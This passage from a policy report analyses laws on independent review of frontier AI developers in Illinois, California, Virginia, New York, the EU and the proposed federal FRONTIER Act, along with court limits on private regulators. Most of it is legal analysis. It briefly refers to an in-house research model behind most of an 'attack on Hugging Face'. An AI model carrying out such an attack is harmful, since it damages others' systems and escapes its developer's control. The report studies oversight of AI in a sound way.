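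The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. These must take account of lapses in standards, documentation or cybersecurity, false statements in applications or reports, conflicts that damage independence, and conduct that calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question. Missing a danger is not itself on the list, though a bad enough mistake could cast doubt on an IVO's competence. The law does not require the agency to recheck an IVO's work, so the agency might learn of such a mistake only from an accident or a rival.

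An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The limit on the rate could stop a company from hiding a reward in an inflated fee. But a market rate can be too low, as it was in Gujarat. If developers choose reviewers mainly on price and convenience, the market rate for an AI review could fall to the price of a superficial one.

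SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI model in California. It also gives IVOs no right of access, so a developer that hires one still decides by contract what to show it. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes in its governance and funding, but the report does not have to include what the IVO found at any company.

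#### What an audit is worth in court

The final law drops the early draft's presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

A developer could tell a jury that it had submitted to an audit, and the jury could still find that it had been careless. The clause also refers only to the audit having taken place, not to its result. A victim's lawyer would presumably want the jury to hear what the auditor found, and an audit full of warnings that the developer ignored could badly hurt its case. The clause does not require the auditor to be an IVO, so an audit by an ordinary auditor that followed a recognised standard might help a developer in court just as much.

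This is a far weaker reward than the legal shield Ball proposed, so victims keep their right to sue but developers have less reason to volunteer. Companies that already want outside review, or whose customers demand it, are the most likely to hire an IVO under SB 813.

#### The register of auditors

The companion law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates the public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Registration therefore works like a licence, except that applicants do not have to pass a test of skill. They pay a fee and describe their business, methods and qualifications.

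An audit is covered if it examines the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires Larkspur to follow its framework, so checking whether it had done so would count. Measuring its model's knowledge of biology, or judging whether the framework was good enough, probably would not. An organisation like METR might do much of its current work without registering.

AB 1405's rules on independence are more detailed than those of Illinois. An auditor may not review anything it helped to design or run. Anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit while working for the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

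The report must list anything the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in its access. Such a list would have been useful in several of the voluntary reviews, where outsiders could not easily tell what a reviewer had missed. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

Licensed accountants and their firms follow their own profession's standards instead of these independence rules. If the agency thinks an accounting firm has broken the law, it refers the case to the state's accountancy board. This is not an obvious loophole, because accountants' independence standards are long-established and fairly strict. However, the board would have to judge work on frontier AI, which is far from its usual business.

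#### The September order

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom decided that they were moving too slowly. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the agency to meet earlier deadlines:

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
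| Ban audits by unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | No change |

Auditors will therefore be able to register for 13 months before they are required to. Although a governor can tell an agency to work faster, the governor has no power to set an earlier date for a ban that the Legislature has scheduled for 2029.

The earlier date for IVO criteria could help Illinois, where developers will need auditors from January 2028, eight months after California is due to publish its criteria. A California designation would be some evidence of an auditor's competence, although Illinois law gives it no special weight. Under SB 813, the agency must also let reviewers reuse work done for similar laws where practicable, so one audit might eventually serve both states.

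The order asked for advice on requiring large developers to host IVOs on site and have them verify the developers' safety frameworks. In November the state published recommendations for mandatory independent verification, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Until the Legislature acts, IVOs will have official status but no guaranteed work.

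### Virginia: a study and nothing more

Virginia has passed a law about IVOs but has not created any. The original bill would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, according to *HB797* (2026), a page from VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. Legislators replaced the licence with a study before passing the bill.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible and what effect it would have. The IVOs would assess whether AI models and applications follow standards for preventing injury and property damage. The General Assembly also asked the commission to examine other states' practices, ways to tell whether safety measures work, and the cost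 to the state.

The commission's report was due by November 1, 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills* (2026). Whatever the commission recommends, legislators would have to pass another law before Virginia could license or designate a reviewer.

Connecticut has gone further than Virginia, though it has received less attention. In May 2026 its legislature passed a pilot programme in which the state sets safety goals and IVOs check whether AI products meet them (Fathom, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and a company that passes gets a seal of approval that gives it some help if it is sued. The pilot passed four months before Newsom signed SB 813, so California's claim to have the first such framework is doubtful. Fathom praised the Connecticut bill, having campaigned for the idea. The bill's design follows Hadfield and Clark's market more closely than SB 813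 does.

### The European Union: experts with the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a lower threshold than the American states. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Illinois. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act also requires conformity assessments, which Cooley compares with Illinois's audits, for particular high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. But it lets developers of frontier models do the testing themselves.

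Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluate AI models through its AI Office. The office may do so if the documents a company has supplied are not enough to show whether it is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf, and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

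An evaluation could run as follows:

1. The AI Office asks a company for documents about a model and finds that they do not settle its concerns.
2. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about the model, its internal tests and its safeguards.
3. The Commission formally requests access, explains its reasons, sets a deadline and states the fine for refusing.
4. AI Office staff, appointed experts or both test the model.
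5. If the results raise a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk. It can also tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses access or disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. Illinois could fine the same company $1 million for a first violation.

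This arrangement avoids the main weakness of review paid for by the developer, because the company neither chooses the expert nor decides whether to rehire them. The experts must have relevant skills, be able to work objectively and be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. Independence could be hard to find in so small a field. An evaluator with a current contract at OpenAI would have trouble qualifying, and the Commission would have to decide whether METR's use of free model access from several developers also compromises its independence. METR already advises the AI Office, but advising officials is different from testing a model that a company is compelled to make available.

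The Commission can draw its experts from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent specialists. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. It cannot enter a company or test a model on its own authority, so its influence depends on whether the Commission acts on its warnings.

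The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Article 92 sets no schedule for evaluations, so a European developer could go years without one if the AI Office had no particular concern or lacked the staff to pursue it. Illinois, by contrast, will require an audit every year.

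#### The Code of Practice

Routine outside testing in Europe depends on a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Companies that sign promise to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators exist, but it weakens the promise when reviewers are scarce and most in demand.

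The Code deals with several of the complaints that evaluators have made about voluntary work:

- **Time.** It gives 20 business days as an example of a reasonable period for most evaluations.
- **Access after release.** Companies should give suitable outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards.
- **Retaliation.** Companies promise not to punish evaluators, legally or technically, for publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as responsible disclosure of security flaws.

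OpenAI had already signed the Code when it gave SecureBio four business days with its Astra model. This suggests that a flexible promise does little to protect a reviewer when a release date is close. It was not necessarily a breach, because the Code gives 20 days only as an example and a company can use several evaluators.

The Code lets a developer choose its evaluator and does not forbid the developer from paying that evaluator. A company that has not signed the Code may refuse outside testing if it can show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The AI Office can ask whether signatories have kept their promises, and the Commission takes commitments in the Code into account when it sets fines.

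Together, Article 92 and the Code resemble the arrangement at American nuclear plants, where industry reviewers visit regularly and the government can also inspect for itself. Illinois has a regular audit, but its officials receive only a redacted report and have no power to test a model. California could develop a trusted profession of reviewers, but it has neither a regular audit nor an inspectorate. The European system provides for both, though its regular review depends on a voluntary code and its inspectorate is new.

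### What each law gives a reviewer

| Law | Recognition | Duty to undergo review | Access | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | None; the developer picks an auditor that meets the legal criteria | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | All "reasonably necessary" materials, subject to the developer's security rules | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to stop a model |
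| California SB 813 | The state designates IVOs; criteria due in May 2027 | None | None | An audit is relevant but not conclusive in court |
| California AB 1405 | Public register, compulsory for compliance auditors from 2029 | None | None, but the auditor must report gaps in access | The auditor can lose its registration |
| Virginia's 2026 law | None; orders a study | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission appoints experts | Only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model | The model and its source code, on the Commission's demand | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
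| EU Code of Practice | None; the developer picks a qualified evaluator | Only for companies that sign, with exceptions | Enough access and time for the tests, by promise | Keeping the promises helps to show compliance with the Act |

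## Proposals to license and assign reviewers: the FRONTIER Act and California's expert report

No American law yet requires an outsider to judge whether a frontier developer's safety framework is good enough. Illinois will require only a check that the developer follows its framework, and California will recognise qualified reviewers without guaranteeing them any work. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require reviews of both compliance and adequacy, and would license the organisations that judge adequacy. Experts advising California's governor have gone further and suggested that the state might choose each developer's reviewer.

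Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the act began as part of a 269-page draft on AI policy, which the two representatives split into 11 bills to suit the committee system. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme.

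### Two tiers of review

The bill applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and sorts them by money.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Required review | Yearly compliance audit | The same audit, plus a continuing adequacy assessment |
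| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | For the adequacy assessment, a licensed IVO |

A developer must meet both financial tests to fall into a tier. A research company that spent $15 billion but earned almost nothing would fall into neither tier. Some AI start-ups raise billions before they sell a product.

The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, including the rules on choosing and paying the auditor. But the federal auditor would have access to staff and computer systems, which the Illinois law does not mention, and would have to assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The fines are also heavier. Each day of a violation counts separately and can bring a fine of up to $1 million, so a developer that went 100 days without an auditor could owe up to $100 million.

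It is unclear whether officials would see the full audit. One clause lets them request the report with the developer's redactions, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form.

The adequacy assessment covers the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards. It also covers models used only in-house, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, if they are above the computing threshold. The IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff, and its report must describe any important limits on what it saw.

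The developer still chooses its IVO and would presumably pay it, since the bill provides no other funding. The bill bans fees that depend on the result only in its clause on compliance audits, so the Under Secretary would have to write a similar rule for IVOs.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer with the biology test, has grown into the upper tier and hired Harrow, which now has a licence. Harrow finds that Larkspur marked refusals as wrong answers and so understated what its model knows. Harrow recommends that Larkspur repeat the test with the refusals removed and add special filters before releasing the model. The FRONTIER Act then sets these deadlines:

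| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Harrow sends its report to Larkspur and the Under Secretary at the same time |
| 14 | Larkspur tells Harrow in writing what it has done or plans to do |
| 21 | Harrow gives Larkspur a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough |
| 30 | Larkspur sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes Harrow's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

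Harrow must report at least every six months. If it learns between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell Larkspur and the Under Secretary.

Sending the report to both at once makes it harder for Larkspur to bargain over the wording. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the investigators and OpenAI exchanged drafts for more than three weeks. If officials think Larkspur has removed too much from the public copy, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, and the Under Secretary must do so within 30 days. But Larkspur does not have to publish Harrow's later opinion, so the public could read that Harrow had found a problem and never learn whether Harrow thought Larkspur had fixed it.

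Suppose Larkspur agrees to repeat the test but refuses to add the filters, and Harrow calls that inadequate. Larkspur can release the model anyway. The bill punishes a developer for denying access, missing a deadline or misleading the Under Secretary, but it does not clearly require a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary could partly close this gap by setting strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks, because developers must follow their frameworks.

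### Stopping a model in an emergency

If Harrow decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. The process has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an urgent case the order can come first. It lasts up to 45 days, and the developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
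2. If the Secretary then makes a formal finding of imminent catastrophic risk, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on fresh findings.

Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years. A developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Until the final order is issued, it can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

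These are strong powers, but they depend on one official. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a referral. It also bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk by any other route. This protects developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary were unwilling to act, no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground.

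A larger problem is that the bill lets government act only when catastrophe is imminent, even if a developer's safeguards are already inadequate. A model with weak biological safeguards might be dangerous for a year before anyone could show that a disaster was close. Fathom (2026) supports the bill but has asked Congress to let government push companies to close gaps in their safeguards earlier. Trahan has since accepted the point. In November she outlined a revised bill under which officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

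### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO must judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The FRONTIER Act defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

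Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $200 billion a year and carries a 1% chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. If Harrow values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the expected loss is $100 billion a year. The benefits are twice as large, so the model passes. Most people would probably consider a 1% yearly chance of a million deaths unacceptable, especially if they bore the risk and others received most of the benefits.

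The definition also compares only totals, which would let a developer skip cheap precautions. In this example, a $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would favour adding it, but the model would pass the bill's test without it.

For the worst disasters, the verdict would depend on probabilities that no test can measure. If the disaster could kill all eight billion people, the model would pass under the same arithmetic at a yearly chance of one in a million (an expected loss of $80 billion a year) and fail at one in 100,000 ($800 billion), and no reviewer can reliably tell those chances apart. The reviewer would also have to forecast the model's economic value, probably from the developer's own figures.

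A standard that allowed no catastrophic risk would be unworkable, because no reviewer could show that the risk was zero. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, although they have clinical trials to measure both. Fathom likes that the bill holds developers and reviewers to one public standard. But that standard would be much better if it also set a ceiling on risk and required any safeguard that was clearly worth its cost.

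### Getting and losing a licence

An organisation applying to become an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe and check corrective action, and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk. Taken literally, the second condition is impossible to meet, because a developer can ignore even an excellent reviewer. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on licensing decisions.

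The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading, or the IVO has seriously departed from it;
- the IVO has lost its independence from the industry;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has not met its other legal duties;
- models it verified do not meet the standard of acceptable risk.

An exception to the last ground lets an IVO keep its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the only failure was the developer's refusal to carry out the remedy.

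This comes close to Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensing private regulators by their results. Making revocation compulsory once the Under Secretary has made the finding also responds to the worry that officials will hesitate to punish a reviewer on which powerful companies rely. But a reluctant official can avoid making the finding, and would be strongly tempted to if there were few IVOs, because the bill gives a developer no grace period when its reviewer loses its licence.

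The exception for problems already reported also encourages IVOs to list every conceivable weakness and recommend a remedy for each, because this is safer for them than concentrating on the few that matter. Developers might then receive such long lists that they stop taking them seriously.

The bill lets the Under Secretary check the accuracy of an IVO's reports by ordering, at any time, an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This would resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat if a different IVO did the assessment without warning, but the bill doesn't require either condition.

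#### Immunity from lawsuits

A licensed IVO could be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if its "willful misconduct" caused death or serious physical injury. The bill borrows that term from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that law, the wrongdoer must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious and very large risk. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

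An IVO would never be liable for carelessness alone. The women who sued TÜV Rheinland over their breast implants won by proving negligence, so they would have lost under this rule. If a cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had lied.

The usual defence of such immunity is that few organisations would take the work without it. A nonprofit like METR could not pay the damages from a catastrophe, and insurers might refuse to insure it. These are good reasons to limit damages for honest mistakes, but weak reasons to protect a grossly negligent reviewer.

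Immunity also makes deterrence depend mostly on the threat of losing the licence. In the invented figures for Harrow, honesty was more profitable if the government revoked the licence in more than two-thirds of proven cases. If immunity cut Harrow's other losses from $10 million to $2 million, honesty would be more profitable only if the government revoked the licence in more than 93% of proven cases.

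The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations but, as in Illinois, its fines apply only to developers. An IVO that lies to the government might still face prosecution under the general federal law against false statements. Unlike Ball's plan, the bill gives developers no immunity in return for accepting review, so victims could still sue the company that built the model.

### The danger of a bottleneck

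The duty to hire an IVO would take effect one year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first licence came a year later, very large developers would have until March 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first regular reports might not arrive until that autumn.

A single IVO would be enough to start the compliance period for every very large developer, even if it had room for only one client. Unlike the European Code of Practice, the FRONTIER Act has no exception for a developer that searches for a reviewer and cannot find one. If several developers had to compete for two or three IVOs, the IVOs could raise their prices or take on more work than they could do well. Developers would also have a strong argument for asking the Under Secretary to lower the licence requirements.

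The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, as long as it remains responsible for the whole. A large auditing firm could hold the licence and hire a specialist to test for biological risks. But the same conflict-of-interest rules apply to subcontractors, which would exclude some of the people who know the field best.

GAO, Congress's audit office, would report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, their independence from industry and any barriers to new ones. These reports would give legislators early warning of problems, but the first is due one year after the bill becomes law, possibly before any IVO has started work.

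The licensing office could be a bottleneck too. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write most of the rules, including those for licences. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill provides no budget or hiring authority and creates a new office instead of making more use of CAISI, which already tests models. This criticism is persuasive, since the bill authorises fees only for registering large developers and those fees would not pay for the much harder job of judging IVOs. In her November outline, Trahan proposed an Office of AI Security within the Commerce Department, which may answer part of the objection.

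### Powerful models below the threshold

None of these powers would apply to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, unless it was a modified or derived version of a model under an emergency order. But training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a developer with better training methods or data can reach the same ability with less computation.

A company would count as a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but its safety framework and the IVO's assessment would have to cover only the models above the threshold. If the company then released a model that used less computation but was more capable than any earlier model, the law might not require any outside review of it.

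The problem will grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Developers might also deliberately stay just under the threshold, although the bill makes this harder by counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

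The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. This is odd, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a computing threshold. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford to cross it, but the money tests already exclude small companies.

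The simplest fix would be to let the Under Secretary move the threshold in both directions. It might be better to cover every model that comes close to the best on a broad set of tests, much as Brundage and colleagues define the frontier. Officials would find this harder to check than a count of operations, and a developer could dispute the choice of tests. The bill could reduce such disputes by using the financial tests to decide which companies it covers, then requiring those companies to include all their most capable models in the review, however they trained them.

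Illinois uses the same threshold for its audits. California's SB 53 does too, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the problem extends beyond the federal bill.

### California's expert report

In November 2026 four experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California require independent testing of AI models. They also recommended turning the state's voluntary designation of IVOs into a licence that officials could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or lacked technical skill, CalMatters reported.

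The panel's most important suggestion for independence is that the state consider assigning reviewers to developers. This is a change of emphasis from the plan that one panel member, Gillian Hadfield, proposed with Jack Clark, which let developers choose among licensed regulators. Assignment would prevent Larkspur from replacing Harrow after a bad report.

The state would then need a fair way to assign reviewers. If officials could choose freely, a reviewer might worry about pleasing them, especially if the state wanted to keep a large employer happy. A lottery would avoid this, but it needs several eligible reviewers. If California had four licensed IVOs and three were ineligible because they had recently worked for the developer, only one would be left to draw. Assignment may therefore have to wait until there are more reviewers, or rely on IVOs that combine staff from several organisations.

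The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. Unlike the pooled funds that others have proposed to make reviewers independent, the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than to the reviewers. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a $1 million review would raise $100,000 for CalCompute. The surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough review than a superficial one, so a flat levy on developers would raise the same money with less harm to the reviews.

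Other recommendations would give reviewers better information. The state would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation without endorsing every proposal. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers, so those measures may come before changes to auditing. The report has no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills based on it when they return to Sacramento on December 7.

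### New York's bill for accredited verifiers

New York already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add a yearly compliance audit by a "third party verifier". At first, developers could hire anyone with no financial stake in them. A state office would have to set up an accreditation system by July 2028, and from January 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the audits. The delay would give new reviewers time to gain experience before they need accreditation, but they would face less scrutiny while they are still inexperienced.

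The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework and say where the framework was too vague to audit. It would also check whether the developer had a legal reason for each redaction in its published documents, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk matched the verifier's findings. That last check would cover Larkspur's claim about its 54% biology score. The verifier would not have to judge whether Larkspur's 60% danger threshold made sense, so the review would fall short of an adequacy assessment.

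The New York verifier would have a stronger position than the Illinois auditor in two ways. The verifier, not the developer, would write and publish the summary, and officials could inspect the full report without redactions. The state office could also set minimum levels of access and bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time afterwards. But developers would still choose their verifiers, even after accreditation began.

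The Senate bill went to committee in May 2026. The matching bill in the New York State Assembly, *A. 11636* (2026), followed in late July, after the regular session had ended. Bills in New York lapse at the end of each two-year term, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027 unless legislators pass it before then.

### State laws and the prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would probably block the New York bill and mandatory review in California. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary lists the Illinois audit law among those the Act would displace.

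In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Without one, a developer might have to give much the same evidence to a different auditor in each state, and the states would compete for the same few reviewers. But a national rule based on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also prevent any state from trying a better one.

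ARI, an advocacy group, called the bill an improvement on the earlier draft but criticised this limit on state laws. It also objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which is slightly too strong, since any member of the public could report a critical safety incident in confidence. But as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who did so. Staff may therefore be afraid to say much to an IVO, even though it would have a right to interview them.

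OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had never before backed a federal mandate for outside review. Its support makes the auditing provisions more likely to survive, though OpenAI has not committed to every detail that would make them effective.

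The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which gave them a reason to wait for a stronger bill.

Trahan's November outline would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a separate bill on testing and auditing that would also let states go further.

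The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

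## How far courts let governments rely on private reviewers

The FRONTIER Act leaves emergency shutdowns to the Secretary of Commerce rather than IVOs, which makes the bill easier to defend in court under the private nondelegation doctrine. This rule of American constitutional law forbids the government to give regulatory power to private bodies, including nonprofits, that it does not supervise. Judges base it partly on the separation of powers, because the Constitution gives the president the power to carry out the law, and partly on the right to due process.

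### From coal prices to phone bills

The doctrine took shape in two cases about coal. A 1935 law bound every mine to wages and hours that the largest producers had negotiated with miners. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck the law down because it let private businesses regulate their own competitors. Congress then had a federal commission set minimum coal prices. Boards of producers could propose prices, which the commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

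AI developers are free to agree privately to review one another, as nuclear companies do through INPO. But under *Carter*, a law that made the largest developers' verdicts binding on a smaller rival would probably be unconstitutional.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a private nonprofit's role in calculating the figures behind what telephone companies must pay into a fund that makes service affordable across the country. The Court allowed this because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, can revise its figures and sets the final rate. The challengers objected that the FCC rubber-stamps the nonprofit's work. The Court replied that it was enough for the figures to need the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

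An agency could pass the constitutional test even if it accepted every AI reviewer's report without understanding it. The failures at Boeing and the credit rating agencies show that such supervision achieves little.

### The horse-racing dispute

The hardest current cases concern a private body that enforces rules. In 2020 Congress put a nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's policy. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this arrangement put the private body above the agency. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, change or add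 to the rules, and the Fifth Circuit now accepts that part of the law.

The Authority can also investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue. Anyone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, and both can decide the case afresh. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law in December 2025, ruling that this was enough supervision, but the Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026.

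Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit that an appeal comes too late, because by then the private Authority has already searched, charged and fined someone. In one case, the Authority's investigators searched a trailer where a veterinarian had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance, and the veterinarian received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. The administrative judge upheld the punishment, and the FTC declined to hear a further appeal. Penalties take effect at once unless an official pauses them, and people who settle may never get a ruling from the FTC. The FTC has no role when the Authority sues for an injunction.

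The Sixth Circuit had reasoned that the FTC could fix such problems itself, for instance by requiring the Authority to ask permission before each enforcement action. Duncan replied that an agency cannot change how Congress has divided powers. Legislators who want an agency to control AI reviewers should therefore write the agency's powers into the statute rather than leave them to later regulations.

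*Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) defends the law with the example of a jockey whom the Authority accuses of striking a horse too often. The FTC could watch the same video and count the strikes itself, so the Authority's decision would amount to a recommendation. The example helps the government because the challengers attacked the law as a whole, and such a challenge fails if the law has even one valid use. But it is a poor guide to AI review, because an official can count whip strikes in minutes, while deciding afresh whether an AI model is safe might take months and a staff of experts.

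Officials review few of the Authority's decisions. Texas, one of the challengers, told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the Authority had issued more than 2,000 rulings on racetrack safety and taken more than 375 enforcement actions on doping and medication. SCOTUSblog reported that an administrative judge had reviewed sanctions in 13 cases. That is about one in 180 decisions, although many people may have accepted a small fine because they knew they were at fault.

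Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement, and their petitions were pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A third appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had yet to rule again as of June, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. Even a victory for the Authority might not end the dispute, because a court could uphold the law in general and still find that the Authority had used it unconstitutionally against one person. Philip Serpe, a trainer, is challenging a two-year suspension that began while the appeals were still under way, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents him.

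### When the agency has to act first

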